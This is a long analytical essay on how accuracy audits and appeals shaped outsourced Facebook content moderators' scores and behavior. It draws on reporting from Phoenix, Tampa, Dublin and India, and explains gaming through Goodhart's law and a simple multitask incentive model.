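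Randy began bringing a concealed gun to work, partly because fired colleagues kept threatening to come back. He left after about a year. Bob Duncan, who ran Cognizant's moderation business in North America, told Newton the company would look into the safety problems moderators had described. Duncan also said guns were against policy and managers would have acted if they had known. A Facebook spokeswoman said the stories Newton had heard did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors.

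Debrynna Garrett, a former police officer who moderated for Cognizant in Tampa, told Barrett that disputes with auditors led to shouting, physical confrontations and occasionally a fist fight inside the building. "It is incredibly distracting to have that going on day after day," she said. CRN's summary of The Verge's report on Tampa also mentions fist fights, which supports Garrett's account of the fights, but it doesn't connect them to accuracy scores.

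Cognizant told Barrett that it investigated all threats of violence thoroughly and fired people where appropriate. In a similar 2019 statement about Tampa, which Business Insider quotes, it had said that it dealt with personnel issues professionally, like any large employer. It did not discuss the appeals in either statement.

The Dublin disputes seem to have been less violent but just as frequent. Valera Zaicev told Barrett that after he moved to CPL's own building, the auditors reviewed his work more intensively and he squabbled with them every day over whether his decisions were right.

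Gray's best-known dispute was about a picture of a baby lying with its eyes closed and its arms limp, with an adult's foot on its chest. He took it to show a violent death and deleted it. His auditor was not sure that the baby was dead, and they debated how one could tell. The auditor would not back down, so the error counted against Gray and the picture went back up on Facebook. In his talk, Gray said that he and the auditor knew each other and that the exchange was not acrimonious. He was upset that they could chat about who was right while the dead baby had stopped mattering.

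The picture's return shows that a dispute could decide more than a moderator's score. It could also decide what users saw.

Disputes were hard on moderators even when everyone stayed polite. "Alex", an anonymous former CPL moderator, told The Irish Times in spring 2019 that the hardest part of the job was going through his errors with the auditor, because he had to watch the same violent material a second or third time while arguing his case. His first error was deleting the first post he reviewed, a video of someone being beaten to death, which did not qualify as gore at the time.

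Alex also said that CPL had raised its target from 95 to 98 percent. If so, the change may have led CPL to let Gray and Sean Burke go, since it cited their mid-90s scores as the reason, and those scores would have been close to acceptable under the old target. According to The World (2019), a radio news program, Burke's score fell below 98 percent and CPL did not extend his contract. Gray believes his symptoms of stress may have contributed to his dismissal. Alex is anonymous and could be someone who later spoke under his own name, so it is safer not to count him as an additional witness.

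CPL told The Irish Times that it took employees' concerns very seriously and was trying to understand what had happened. It told Barrett that it did not comment on work for specific clients. Facebook told The Irish Times that moderators who struggled with accuracy could get more training and a performance improvement plan.

Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president in charge of vendors, gave Barrett the fullest reply. He accepted that an operation of this size would have some situations that were "not optimal" and said Facebook fully investigated any problem site it heard about. He also said the negative reports did not match what he had seen on his visits, where he made a point of talking to moderators out of their bosses' hearing. That is better than interviewing them in front of a manager, but the moderators still knew they were talking to an executive of the client. None of the three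 companies addressed how often auditors reversed their marks.

### What overturned errors do to the score

The only estimate of that rate comes from Clifford Jeudy, who worked with Garrett in Tampa. He told Barrett that auditors had overturned about two thirds of his errors. He said the accuracy scores were "never accurate because we got back so many points".

Call the score before any appeals the raw score. The final score is then

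final score = 100 − (100 − raw score) × (1 − share of errors overturned)

With a raw score of 94 percent, 6 percent of the sampled decisions are marked as errors. If auditors overturn two thirds of those errors, 2 percent remain and the final score is 98 percent, although the moderator's decisions have not changed.

| Raw score | One third of errors overturned | Two thirds of errors overturned |
|---|---|---|
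| 90% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| 92% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| 94% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| 96% | 97.3% | 98.7% |

The final score therefore partly measures how willing and able moderators are to argue. If two moderators make identical decisions and both have a raw score of 94 percent, one who never appeals misses even the 95 percent target, while one who appeals as successfully as Jeudy did meets the 98 percent target.

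Jeudy's rate was probably not typical of Tampa. According to Business Insider, the site averaged about 92 percent. If auditors had overturned two thirds of everyone's errors, the 8 percent that remained would have been a third of the original number, and the raw score would have been only 76 percent. It is more likely that Jeudy won more appeals than his colleagues or overestimates how many he won. The site's official score may also have left out the points that moderators won back.

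Appeals can make a score more accurate. If a moderator and an auditor each get 10 percent of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently of each other, they agree on 82 percent. Half of the 18 percent marked as errors are the auditor's mistakes. If appeals reversed exactly those, the score would rise to 91 percent, one point above the moderator's true accuracy. The extra point comes from posts that both got wrong, which the moderator has no reason to appeal. If the auditor reversed two thirds of the marked errors instead of half, the score would be 94 percent, four points too high.

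Appeals also affect comparisons between people and software. In the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, Meta doesn't specify whether it counted human mistakes before or after appeals. A moderator with a raw score of 94 percent and Jeudy's success rate on appeal would have an error rate of 6 percent before appeals and 2 percent after them. An AI system that made 13 percent fewer mistakes than the moderator had before appeals would still make more than twice as many as the moderator had after them.

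### Were the auditors wrong or worn down?

A high overturn rate could mean that auditors were often wrong and corrected their mistakes when moderators pointed them out. It could also mean that the auditors were right but gave in because they were tired of arguing or afraid.

It is plausible that auditors made many mistakes. At Phoenix they earned hardly more than the moderators, and Jeudy called the process in Tampa "the blind leading the blind". An auditor may also judge a post better the second time, after hearing the moderator's reasons.

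But auditors' mistakes can explain only some of the contested scores. If a post has one right answer and a moderator and an auditor disagree about whether to remove it, one of them is wrong. If two thirds of the errors marked against Jeudy were undeserved, his auditors were wrong about twice as often as he was when they disagreed. That is possible if Jeudy was unusually good at the job. It is harder to believe of a whole site, because the auditors would have to be worse at moderation than the people they were checking.

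The argument that pressure affected scores rests on Randy's experience in the parking lot and Garrett's description of the fights. A moderator might lose his job over a point, and an auditor could end the argument by restoring it. But Gray said that auditors had a reason to stand firm, because other auditors reviewed their decisions, and his own auditor did stand firm about the baby. Newton doesn't report that Randy ever changed a mark because of a threat. The accounts show that moderators pressured auditors, but contain no specific case in which an auditor who believed he was right gave in.

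In many disputes, the rules probably supported both answers about a post. An auditor who gave the point back in such a case was not correcting a mistake, but was not necessarily giving in either.

A blind re-review would help to separate these possibilities. The vendor would give new auditors a sample of posts on which an error had been overturned, mixed with posts on which the error had been upheld and posts that nobody had disputed. The new auditors would not know what the moderator had decided or whether a post had been disputed. If they mostly agreed with the moderator on the overturned posts, the original auditors had been wrong, but if they mostly agreed with the original mark, the original auditors had probably given in. An even split would suggest that the rules were unclear.

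Neither Barrett nor Newton mentions such a test, and the companies did not cite one in their replies. The closest was Facebook's own check of a subset of the auditors' marks. Newton doesn't say whether the employees who did it knew which marks moderators had disputed, or whether they looked at overturned errors separately.

Existing records could also provide weaker evidence with less effort. If auditors judged appeals purely on their merits, moderators just below the target should win no more often than those safely above it, and if anything less often, since they are likely to have made more real mistakes. A cluster of final scores just above 98 percent that is absent from the raw scores would suggest that auditors were giving points to the moderators who needed them.

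### Court cases and other platforms

Some of these witnesses sued, but over psychological trauma rather than disputed scores. Garrett and Jeudy sued Facebook and Cognizant in Florida in February 2020. An amended complaint the next month added other plaintiffs and left Jeudy out. Cognizant (2020) estimated in a filing that the proposed class included 3,042 people.

Lechner Law's *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2020) alleges that the plaintiffs' bosses put them under relentless pressure to enforce the rules better. It also alleges that Facebook wanted an overall error rate of less than 1 percent on posts reported by users, which would be stricter than a 98 percent target.

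A federal judge dismissed the case in May 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Prevails in Case Alleging Content Moderator Trauma* (2021). Some of the same moderators sued Cognizant again and lost again. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Content Moderators' Lawsuit Over Traumatic Work Fails Again* that the court found their allegations of concealment too vague about who should have warned them and when. Neither ruling settled whether Garrett was right about the fights or whether Jeudy was right about his points.

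The Irish case could have produced better evidence of the overturn rate than moderators' memories. Gray, Burke and other former CPL moderators took Facebook and CPL to the High Court in Dublin in December 2019. Their lawyer, Diane Treanor, told VICE News in *Bestiality, Stabbings, and Child Porn* that the process allowed her to request every document the companies held on each moderator. Those documents ought to include the audit marks and appeal results needed to calculate the rate.

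Garrett had a reason to emphasize the fights, because she and the other Tampa plaintiffs argued that pressure over performance made their trauma worse. Jeudy's estimate is less obviously useful to him, although he may remember the appeals he won better than the ones he lost. Randy's account is valuable because he described the same kind of confrontation from the auditor's side. But all the detailed accounts come from three sites between 2017 and 2020, and nearly all are from former staff.

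More recent reporting covers many more places but has less on disputes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, spoke to around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries who worked on platforms including Facebook, TikTok and Tinder. In the Bureau's *My two years reporting on Big Tech’s hidden scandal* (2025), Niamh McIntyre writes that pay for nearly all moderators depended partly on performance targets, with bonuses of up to a quarter of their total salary. Several had lost their jobs for missing targets. Many thought the targets were attainable, while others found them unsustainable.

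She doesn't describe moderators contesting individual errors, so her reporting can't show whether Tampa's disputes were typical. It does show that moderators elsewhere have had money as well as jobs at stake. She recommends that companies explain their targets clearly and let moderators question those they find unreasonable, which is different from letting them appeal a single mark.

There are also fewer moderators left to ask. Cognizant closed its Phoenix and Tampa sites in early 2020. In August 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported layoffs of hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as the platforms turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere.

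## Learning the rules, predicting the auditor and gaming the score

A moderator who wins an appeal raises his accuracy score without changing any of his decisions. Other ways of raising the score do change decisions, and some improve them. Gaming means raising the score without improving decisions, as judged by the standard the score is meant to reflect. At Facebook's vendors, that standard was Facebook's policy. Gaming in this sense doesn't require dishonesty, since a moderator who picks up his auditor's bad habits may sincerely believe that he is learning the rules.

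### Five ways to raise a score

Miguel found the post about sterilizing autistic people offensive but left it up because Facebook's rules allowed it. A moderator could improve his score on posts like this in five ways.

The moderator could learn the policy, including the list of protected characteristics and how to apply it, which would also let him handle a post about a group that hasn't come up before. He could memorize the ruling on this particular sentence, but that wouldn't help him with a different one. He could predict the auditor. If his auditor dislikes the post and always wants it removed, he removes it, whatever the list says. He could shift effort to work that counts toward the score from work that doesn't, such as telling a manager about a gap in the rules. Or he could leave the post up, be marked wrong, and then get the mark changed by arguing with the auditor.

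Learning the policy is the only technique that reliably brings a moderator's decisions closer to it, but other techniques sometimes do too. Predicting the auditor's decisions can help if the auditor understands the policy better than the moderator does, and a moderator who persuades an auditor to correct the auditor's own mistake makes the score more accurate. We therefore can't tell whether a moderator was gaming the score just from the technique used.

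### Two tests

Two tests in the table help distinguish learning the rules, predicting the auditor and gaming the score. The no-audit test is whether the moderator would decide differently if they knew that nobody would audit the decision. The changed-reading test is whether the decision would change if the auditor read the policy differently but the policy itself stayed the same.

| Way of raising the score | No-audit test: does the decision change? | Changed-reading test: does the decision change? |
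|---|---|---|
| Learning the policy | No | No |
| Memorizing rulings | Usually not | Only if the ruling came from the auditor |
| Predicting the auditor | Yes, if the moderator reads the policy differently | Yes |
| Shifting effort | Often | Usually not |
| Changing the mark | No | No |

Both tests look at a moderator's decisions, so they can't distinguish learning the policy from lobbying an auditor to change a mark, which happens after the decision is made. When a mark is contested, it is more useful to ask whether the moderator's argument was about the policy.

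A changed decision on the no-audit test doesn't prove gaming. Some moderators would click "ignore" all day if nobody checked, and an audit that makes them look at the posts is working as intended. The changed-reading test can also wrongly suggest gaming. Where the written rules leave a gap, an auditor's explanation may be the best guidance available, and a moderator can reasonably follow it until the auditor says something else.

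Neither Newton nor Barrett describes a vendor trying either test. The no-audit test would have been hard to run at Phoenix because Facebook chose decisions to audit at random, so moderators couldn't know which ones would be checked. Random sampling prevented the crudest kind of gaming, following the policy only on audited decisions, but it didn't stop moderators from predicting the auditor, which they could do on every post. The changed-reading test would have been easier to run. Cognizant could have given moderators a new auditor known to read a rule differently, and checked whether their decisions under that rule changed within a few weeks.

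### What the Phoenix accounts show

Moderators had a reason to predict the auditor, but there is little direct evidence that they did. Miguel understood that the score measured only agreement, yet Newton says he applied the policy diligently even when it made no sense to him. Newton quotes no moderator who gave an answer they thought was wrong because the auditor preferred it. Diana, a former moderator, complained that contradictory instructions on Workplace were "messing up our numbers". Her remark shows that moderators watched their scores, but not that they changed their decisions to improve those scores.

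*Engineered precarities* (2026), a report that the Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, makes the broader claim that workers may find ways to resist and cheat the systems that manage them. It draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations about data work and content moderation. But its example is of cheating to get work rather than cheating on an audit. After a platform for small online tasks removed a worker, the worker used relatives' accounts to keep working.

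Newton reports several practices that could have raised scores at Phoenix. One was deciding together how to interpret the policy. When moderators conferred about a graphic image during breaking news, they were trying to work out whether it met the criteria for deletion or for a warning. They had good reason to ask this question about the policy even without an audit, so on this evidence they were being diligent.

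A wrong consensus can still raise moderators' scores if the auditors hear the same discussion and come to the same conclusion. Cognizant's managers walked the floor to correct such mistakes, so they evidently did not accept agreement on a wrong answer.

The team leader's rule on images of choking is harder to classify. A moderator who allowed an image because no fingers pressed into the skin was obeying his boss, and he would probably have done so without an audit. But his decision depended on the local reading of Facebook's policy rather than on its text, because he would have stopped if the team leader and the auditors had dropped the rule, even if the text had not changed.

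Accusing that moderator of gaming would be harsh, since he had no better guidance. The team leader may not have been gaming either. Facebook's standards did not explicitly prohibit such images, so somebody had to decide about them. The three former moderators who described the rule to Newton gave no sign that it was meant to protect the score, so a gaming motive is only an inference. The rule could still have raised the score by giving moderators and auditors at the site a shared answer that Facebook had not provided.

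A local rule of this kind does less harm if it lasts only until Facebook answers the question, so it matters that Cognizant's managers discouraged questions. According to Newton, they apparently feared that too many would annoy Facebook. A question could also have lowered the score if Facebook's answer had contradicted a reading that Cognizant's moderators and auditors already shared, but nobody told Newton that managers were thinking of this.

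The problem extended beyond Phoenix. NDTV's *Facebook's Leaked Content Moderation Documents Reveal Serious Problems*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that moderators had no mechanism for telling Facebook about holes in the rules. In *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, moderators told BuzzFeed News that vendors sometimes misinterpreted a policy update and that Facebook's guidance sometimes came far too late. For example, long after moderators had needed a ruling on jokes about Senator John McCain, Facebook told them to allow posts mocking him for dying but not posts mocking him for having cancer.

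When a vendor misinterprets an update, its moderators and auditors are likely to misread it in the same way and agree with each other. The score is then as misleading as if someone had gamed it.

Of these practices, only lobbying auditors was plainly aimed at the score. But a moderator who insisted that a photograph broke the nudity rule was still arguing about the policy, wherever he did it, unlike one who threatened the auditor.

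### Quick decisions in India

There is much better evidence that moderators choose answers for reasons other than the policy, but it concerns speed. In *To let content be or not be* (New Media & Society, 2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India in depth about how they reach decisions. According to the University of Queensland's statement about the research, *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, about as many as Miguel decided in a week. That left them 15 to 20 seconds for each. They also had to be at least 95 percent accurate, the researchers write in their summary for general readers, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025).

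One of the 16, a woman of 28 who moderated audio for an Indian platform, said she would never recommend down-ranking a post (showing it to fewer people) because it took too long. The researchers, watching her work over a shared screen, counted four steps for down-ranking and two for removing a post or ending a live stream. She skipped content the system had flagged for down-ranking, so content such as impersonations often stayed on the platform until another moderator dealt with it.

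According to the university's statement, moderators on some platforms were instead more likely to remove a problematic post altogether than to down-rank it. The two accounts are compatible, since a moderator in a hurry can avoid the four steps either by removing the post or by taking no action. In both cases the length of the procedure affected what happened to the post.

Another moderator worked on profiles with software that highlighted suspect words in yellow. Her supervisor had told her to remove every highlighted word, and the researchers saw that she did so without considering the context.

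The tests don't work well on the audio moderator. She would probably have behaved the same way under a new auditor, or with no audits at all, as long as her employer kept counting how much she reviewed. She was gaming her productivity target by keeping up her numbers without giving each post the treatment it needed. Skipping posts may also have protected her accuracy score, depending on whether the platform's auditors sampled the posts she skipped. The researchers also found that moderators favored content they could handle quickly without drawing a supervisor's attention, which suggests that at least some were thinking about what a supervisor would notice.

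Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that plausibility drives moderators' decisions more than consistency does. If that is right, these moderators were probably not studying their auditors closely, because predicting an auditor takes attention and someone with 15 seconds per item has little to spare. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and the moderators worked for several platforms with different rules. But the researchers could see some of the shortcuts on the screen, so for those they did not have to rely on the moderators' own accounts.

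The researchers recommend standardizing the number of steps for different enforcement actions. This would also test why moderators don't down-rank posts. If they began to do so once it took two steps, the extra clicks had been stopping them, rather than a poor grasp of the rules.

Earlier fieldwork explains why moderators in India took their targets so seriously. Ahmad (2023), in *Who moderates my social media?*, reports on 35 interviews from early 2019, including nine with moderators and six with managers at vendors. Moderators who missed their monthly targets received warnings, then moved to more basic work or a simpler project, and finally lost their jobs if they didn't improve. Many were recent graduates in their first job. Ahmad found little open resistance. Moderators mostly tried to adapt, and those who wanted better pay asked for it individually, usually without success. She does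 not describe anyone gaming a score, though people who fear for their jobs might not mention it to an interviewer.

She gives a fuller account of the same kind of work in *Moderating in Obscurity* (Ahmad and Krzywdzinski, 2022). It notes that Indian vendors rarely use the title "moderator" and instead use titles such as "system analyst" or "process executive". Cognizant also called its moderators in Phoenix "process executives".

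Moderators at Facebook's vendors may have been less tempted to rush. Facebook (2018) insisted that its reviewers were "focused on accuracy, not quotas". Moderators responded, in a Washington Post story that HeraldNet also ran as *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle*, that constant measurement of their accuracy put as much pressure on them as a quota would. If both statements are true, Facebook's moderators would probably have looked for shortcuts that helped them agree with auditors, whereas the Indian moderators looked for shortcuts that helped them work faster. The Indian studies make it more believable that Facebook's moderators did this, but they don't document it.

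More auditing does not necessarily stop moderators from rushing. *Cleaning Up in the Attention Economy*, by the research agency Revealing Reality, draws on 2022 interviews with five moderators at a large, unnamed video platform. They had to review 1,300 to 1,700 videos a day. At 1,700, a moderator working an eight-hour shift without breaks has 17 seconds for each video. Auditors checked about 10 percent of their work, more than ten times as many decisions a week as Facebook sampled from Miguel. One moderator said that too many "bad cases", their term for decisions an auditor marked wrong, reduced the bonus.

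They rushed anyway. Nicolas watched up to four videos at once at four times normal speed, and estimated that he got through 30 to 40 hours of video a day. Caroline sped up cooking videos because the people in them were unlikely to swear. Her shortcut is sensible because it saves attention for videos that are more likely to break the rules, but watching four at once is harder to justify. Christian once passed a video with Russian captions after watching it at four times normal speed, and his manager told him to watch it again at normal speed.

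### Memorized rulings

Chatterjee and colleagues also found that moderators reduce the guidelines to a private list of dos and don'ts, covering clear violations that are easy to remember. Such a list could be a sign of diligence or of gaming, and an observer often cannot tell which by watching the moderator use it.

Moderators have good reason to memorize past rulings. Facebook compiled rulings on hard questions and expected moderators to consult them. It wrote in *Hard Questions* (2018) that in theory two people reviewing the same post would always make the same decision. Remembering how Facebook decided a case last week is a good way to achieve that consistency. Memory is also useful because so much content comes back. The moderators at the video platform saw removed videos soon reappear, and Caroline said that once a trend started she would see it all day long.

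Suppose a third of the posts in a queue repeat cases Facebook has already ruled on, and a moderator gets 90 percent of both the repeats and the other posts right. If he memorizes all those rulings, he will get every repeat right and still 90 percent of the rest, for a score of 93.3 percent. This is not gaming by the definition above, because his decisions on the repeats have come closer to the policy. But he is no better than before at judging a post that nobody has ruled on, so a manager who takes the higher score as a sign of better judgment will overestimate how well he handles new cases.

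Now suppose the auditor who made the rulings had misread the policy. The moderator's score rises by the same amount and for the same reason, but his decisions on a third of the queue are now wrong by Facebook's standard. In both cases, he recognizes a post and gives the answer he remembers.

Learning the rules differs from predicting the auditor in where the ruling comes from, and the moderator may not know the source. Facebook's written commentary, a team leader's improvised rule and an auditor's error mark all reach him as a statement that this kind of image stays up. He could ask where the rule came from, but at Phoenix that meant calling over an expert, who was another contractor, and losing time.

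Even a ruling from Facebook can mislead a moderator who remembers the answer but not the reason. Newton mentions a moderator who removed an excerpt from the Declaration of Independence because it contained the phrase "Indian savages", which the rules prohibited. Facebook later made an exception for the Declaration. A moderator who memorizes the exception will leave the Declaration up, but without understanding why Facebook made it, he may not recognize other historical documents that might deserve the same treatment or know to ask about them.

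Moderators could not do the job by memorizing answers alone. Michael, a reviewer at Phoenix who said that tricky decisions regularly stumped him, told Newton that nobody gets through a whole shift already knowing every answer. A fair test of whether a moderator has learned the policy is therefore how he decides on posts unlike any he has seen. A weekly score combines those decisions with his decisions on familiar posts.

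### A team that made its own rules

For comparison, Roberts, Wood and Eadon, in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, studied moderators who worked directly for a platform. In late 2020 they interviewed 19 members of the moderation team at a mid-sized chat service, which they call FanBase. Each of the team's 40 or so members was expected to handle 500 reports a week, or one every five minutes or just under. Training took 60 days, and the head of policy put the average salary at $90,000.

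Moderators at FanBase normally asked colleagues for second opinions, and they had to get one before deleting a very large chat room. They argued for an hour or two over what to do about false claims that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Some worried that they were being too lenient toward right-wing users to make up for their own left-wing views. The moderators never quite settled the question, but they ended up warning some of the users.

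Moderators in Phoenix also conferred about difficult posts, but their consensus was only a guess about what Facebook wanted. FanBase's moderators had authority over the policy, so a consensus among them could become the rule. "Trust and Safety at FanBase makes the rules," one of them said, using the industry's name for such teams. They could still adopt a bad rule, but they had much less reason to guess how somebody else would interpret it.

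Roberts and colleagues do not mention accuracy scores, so their study can't show how a team works without them. FanBase's moderators also had better pay, more time per report and more say over which kinds of content they saw, any of which might explain why they took such care. Direct employment alone isn't enough to produce the same result. Revealing Reality describes its five moderators as employees of the video platform, and they had targets, audits and four videos on the screen.

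FanBase's way of working was already under strain by the time of the interviews. One moderator recalled that ten people used to sit in a circle, talk for ten or twenty minutes and leave with a shared understanding that nobody needed to write down. With 40 people this no longer worked, and the company set up a formal policy team. Facebook could have answered more of its moderators' questions, but it had 15,000 of them, too many to reach a shared understanding through informal group discussion.

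### Vendors that mark their own moderators

Cognizant employed both the moderators in Phoenix and the auditors who graded them, so it produced the scores Facebook used to judge Cognizant's work. This was a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone took advantage of it.

Vendors have good reason to care about their scores. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that outsourcing companies around the world compete for the platforms' lucrative contracts, and it quotes Mark Graham, director of the labor research unit Fairwork, as saying that the jobs can easily move from one place to another. Vendors also use their scores to find new clients. Conectys, for example, advertises 94.69 percent accuracy against a target of 91.97 percent.

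A vendor can raise its score honestly by training its moderators better. It can also tell its auditors to give moderators the benefit of the doubt, grant more appeals, or settle unclear questions locally so that everyone on the site gives the same answer. The last three methods cost less than training and don't require any moderator to be dishonest.

Newton reports the local rulings, but not that Cognizant told its auditors to be lenient. Phoenix's repeated failure to meet its target is evidence against such an instruction. So is Cognizant's requirement that an expert approve appeals, which made it harder to win back points. The auditors could still have been somewhat lenient, because the scores might have been even lower otherwise.

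The auditors may have stayed strict because Facebook checked a subset of their marks. How well this check protected Facebook depends on what the company did with the results. Suppose that 92 percent of the sampled decisions at Phoenix would have satisfied Facebook's employees, that lenient auditors raised the score to 95 percent, and that Facebook re-audited a random tenth of the marks. Of 55,000 audited decisions a week, the auditors would have had to pass 1,650 that Facebook would have rejected.

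If Facebook only corrected the mistakes it found, it would have reversed about 165 of the 1,650, and the site's score would have fallen from 95 to 94.7 percent, keeping nearly all of the gain from leniency. If Facebook instead used its own employees' marks as the site's score, the random sample of 5,500 decisions would have given an estimate of 92 percent, give or take 0.7 points, and leniency by Cognizant's auditors would not have affected it. Newton's description fits either procedure.

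A check of the second kind would also have discouraged Cognizant from inventing rules, because Facebook's employees had no reason to know about the finger test for choking. Cognizant's auditors would have had to predict what Facebook's employees would decide. That would be much better than predicting a contractor's habits, provided that those employees knew the policy well or could ask the people who wrote it.

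The arrangement in India seems to have offered less protection. Ahmad found that vendors' own quality analysts monitored moderators' performance and, on some contracts, also made the final decision on posts that moderators had only tagged. On those contracts, the analyst decided both what happened to the post and whether the moderator was right about it. Ahmad doesn't describe a second check by the platform.

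Even the better version of Facebook's check would have helped individual moderators little. If Facebook's employees had re-audited a tenth of the marks, they would have reviewed five or six of Miguel's decisions a week. That is far too few to give him a score, so his score, and therefore his job, would still have depended mostly on how a Cognizant auditor interpreted the policy.

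## Why a target changes the behavior it measures

Facebook wanted moderators to make good decisions, but its vendors scored them on agreement with an auditor, which is easier to count. Social scientists have studied this kind of substitution since at least the 1950s and found it in factories, banking, schools and hospitals. The problem it causes is usually called Goodhart's law.

### Three versions of Goodhart's law

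In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with incomes and prices had been most stable. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside, based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

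In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

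The best-known wording came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Universities still have this problem. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics who choose research topics to suit journals and work on their teaching indicators, sometimes just to survive in a demanding system.

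Goodhart's version is about the relationship between two quantities. A central bank could count the money supply correctly and still find that it no longer predicted inflation. Campbell describes damage to both the number and the work. At Facebook's vendors, a successful appeal against a correct error mark would make the score less accurate, and arguing over the mark would take time away from moderation. Strathern's version is the simplest and, taken literally, the least plausible, because a moderator who scores 60 percent is almost certainly worse at the job than one who scores 97, whether or not the score is a target.

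In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies reads Goodhart's law as a warning against targeting a stand-in for the thing you care about. He objects that people who quote Strathern's wording make Goodhart sound opposed to targets in general. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a good target for a campaign to eliminate smallpox.

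He is right about what Goodhart said, but his advice to target the thing itself is hard to follow in content moderation. Nobody has a list of the right decisions for Facebook's posts, so any accuracy target has to rely on someone's judgment of what was right. Even the number of smallpox infections would be less reliable if local officials reported it themselves and lost their jobs when it rose.

### Four mechanisms

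Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can weaken its connection to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind can occur without anyone changing their behavior. If a measure equals the goal plus some random error, the people with the highest scores will tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose that 1,000 moderators all have a true accuracy of exactly 95 percent and an auditor checks 55 decisions by each in a week. About 60 moderators will get a perfect score. If the vendor promotes those 60 to auditor because of their scores, it will have chosen them entirely by luck.

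Real moderators differ in ability, so a high score is still some evidence of skill. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the benefit of choosing the highest scores depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing the highest scores still helps, but less than the scores suggest. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores can go with worse results. Errors in an accuracy score are limited because the score can't exceed 100. But if a few moderators could raise their scores far more by pressuring auditors than anyone could through skill, those moderators might make up most of the top of the ranking.

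Regressional error can't fully explain what Goodhart saw. Banks had picked the measures with the best records, so some decline was likely, but regression alone would have brought those measures back toward the others, not made them the worst.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range of scores breaks down at very high ones. Suppose 90 percent of posts are clear, and a moderator who knows the policy gets all of those right and agrees with the auditor on half of the rest, for a score of 95 percent. Up to that point, he could raise his score by learning the policy. To reach 98 percent, he has to agree with the auditor on eight in ten of the unclear posts, which requires learning how that auditor tends to judge them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation,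 and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate. A vendor that found a 95 percent target useful would have little warning that a 98 percent target might work differently.

In the causal kind, whoever set the measure acts on it in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning. If Facebook had told auditors to stop marking borderline errors, the score at Phoenix would have risen even though moderators' decisions had not improved.

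Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of whoever set the target. A moderator who waits by an auditor's car to get a point back wants to keep his job, whether or not the score stays useful to Facebook. The same leniency would be causal Goodhart if Facebook ordered it, but adversarial if Cognizant ordered it to impress Facebook.

Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects" here, named after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their model, the agent's new goal is his old goal plus the regulator's measure. People may still want to be rid of snakes, but the bounty gives them another reason to act, which may outweigh that wish. Similarly, a moderator's need for points may outweigh how much they care about the job.

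### When part of the job is scored

Economists had already worked out what a worker with such a mixed goal will do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses as its leading example a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. The paper's model shows how both predictions could be correct.

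A small version of it has one worker and two kinds of effort. Scored effort, *a*, raises the measured result, and unscored effort, *b*, does not. The worker cares about both to the same degree, *t*, and receives *w* for each unit of *a*. Effort costs him (a² + b²)/2 + g·a·b, so each additional unit is more tiring than the one before. The last term makes the two kinds compete: if *g* is positive, work on one makes work on the other more costly. He chooses *a* and *b* to maximize

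t(a + b) + w·a − (a² + b²)/2 − g·a·b

He will increase each kind of effort until another unit costs him as much as it brings, which gives two conditions:

a + g·b = t + w

b + g·a = t

For values of *g* between 0 and 1, and as long as *b* doesn't fall below zero, the solution is

a = [t(1 − g) + w] / (1 − g²)

b = [t(1 − g) − g·w] / (1 − g²)

With *t* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, raising the reward has these effects:

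| Reward for scored effort (w) | Scored effort (a) | Unscored effort (b) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The worker cares as much about the unscored work in the last row as in the first, but he gives it up because the scored work has made it too burdensome. A manager who looked only at the second column would see effort triple.

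In moderation, *a* is the effort a moderator puts into agreeing with the auditor: reading the post, checking the reason code, and remembering how the auditor marked a similar case. The unscored effort, *b*, includes telling Facebook about a gap in the rules and helping a new colleague. It also includes taking special care over a post where a mistake could hurt someone, because the score counts every error equally. The two compete because a moderator with 30 seconds for each post has little time for *b* after doing *a*.

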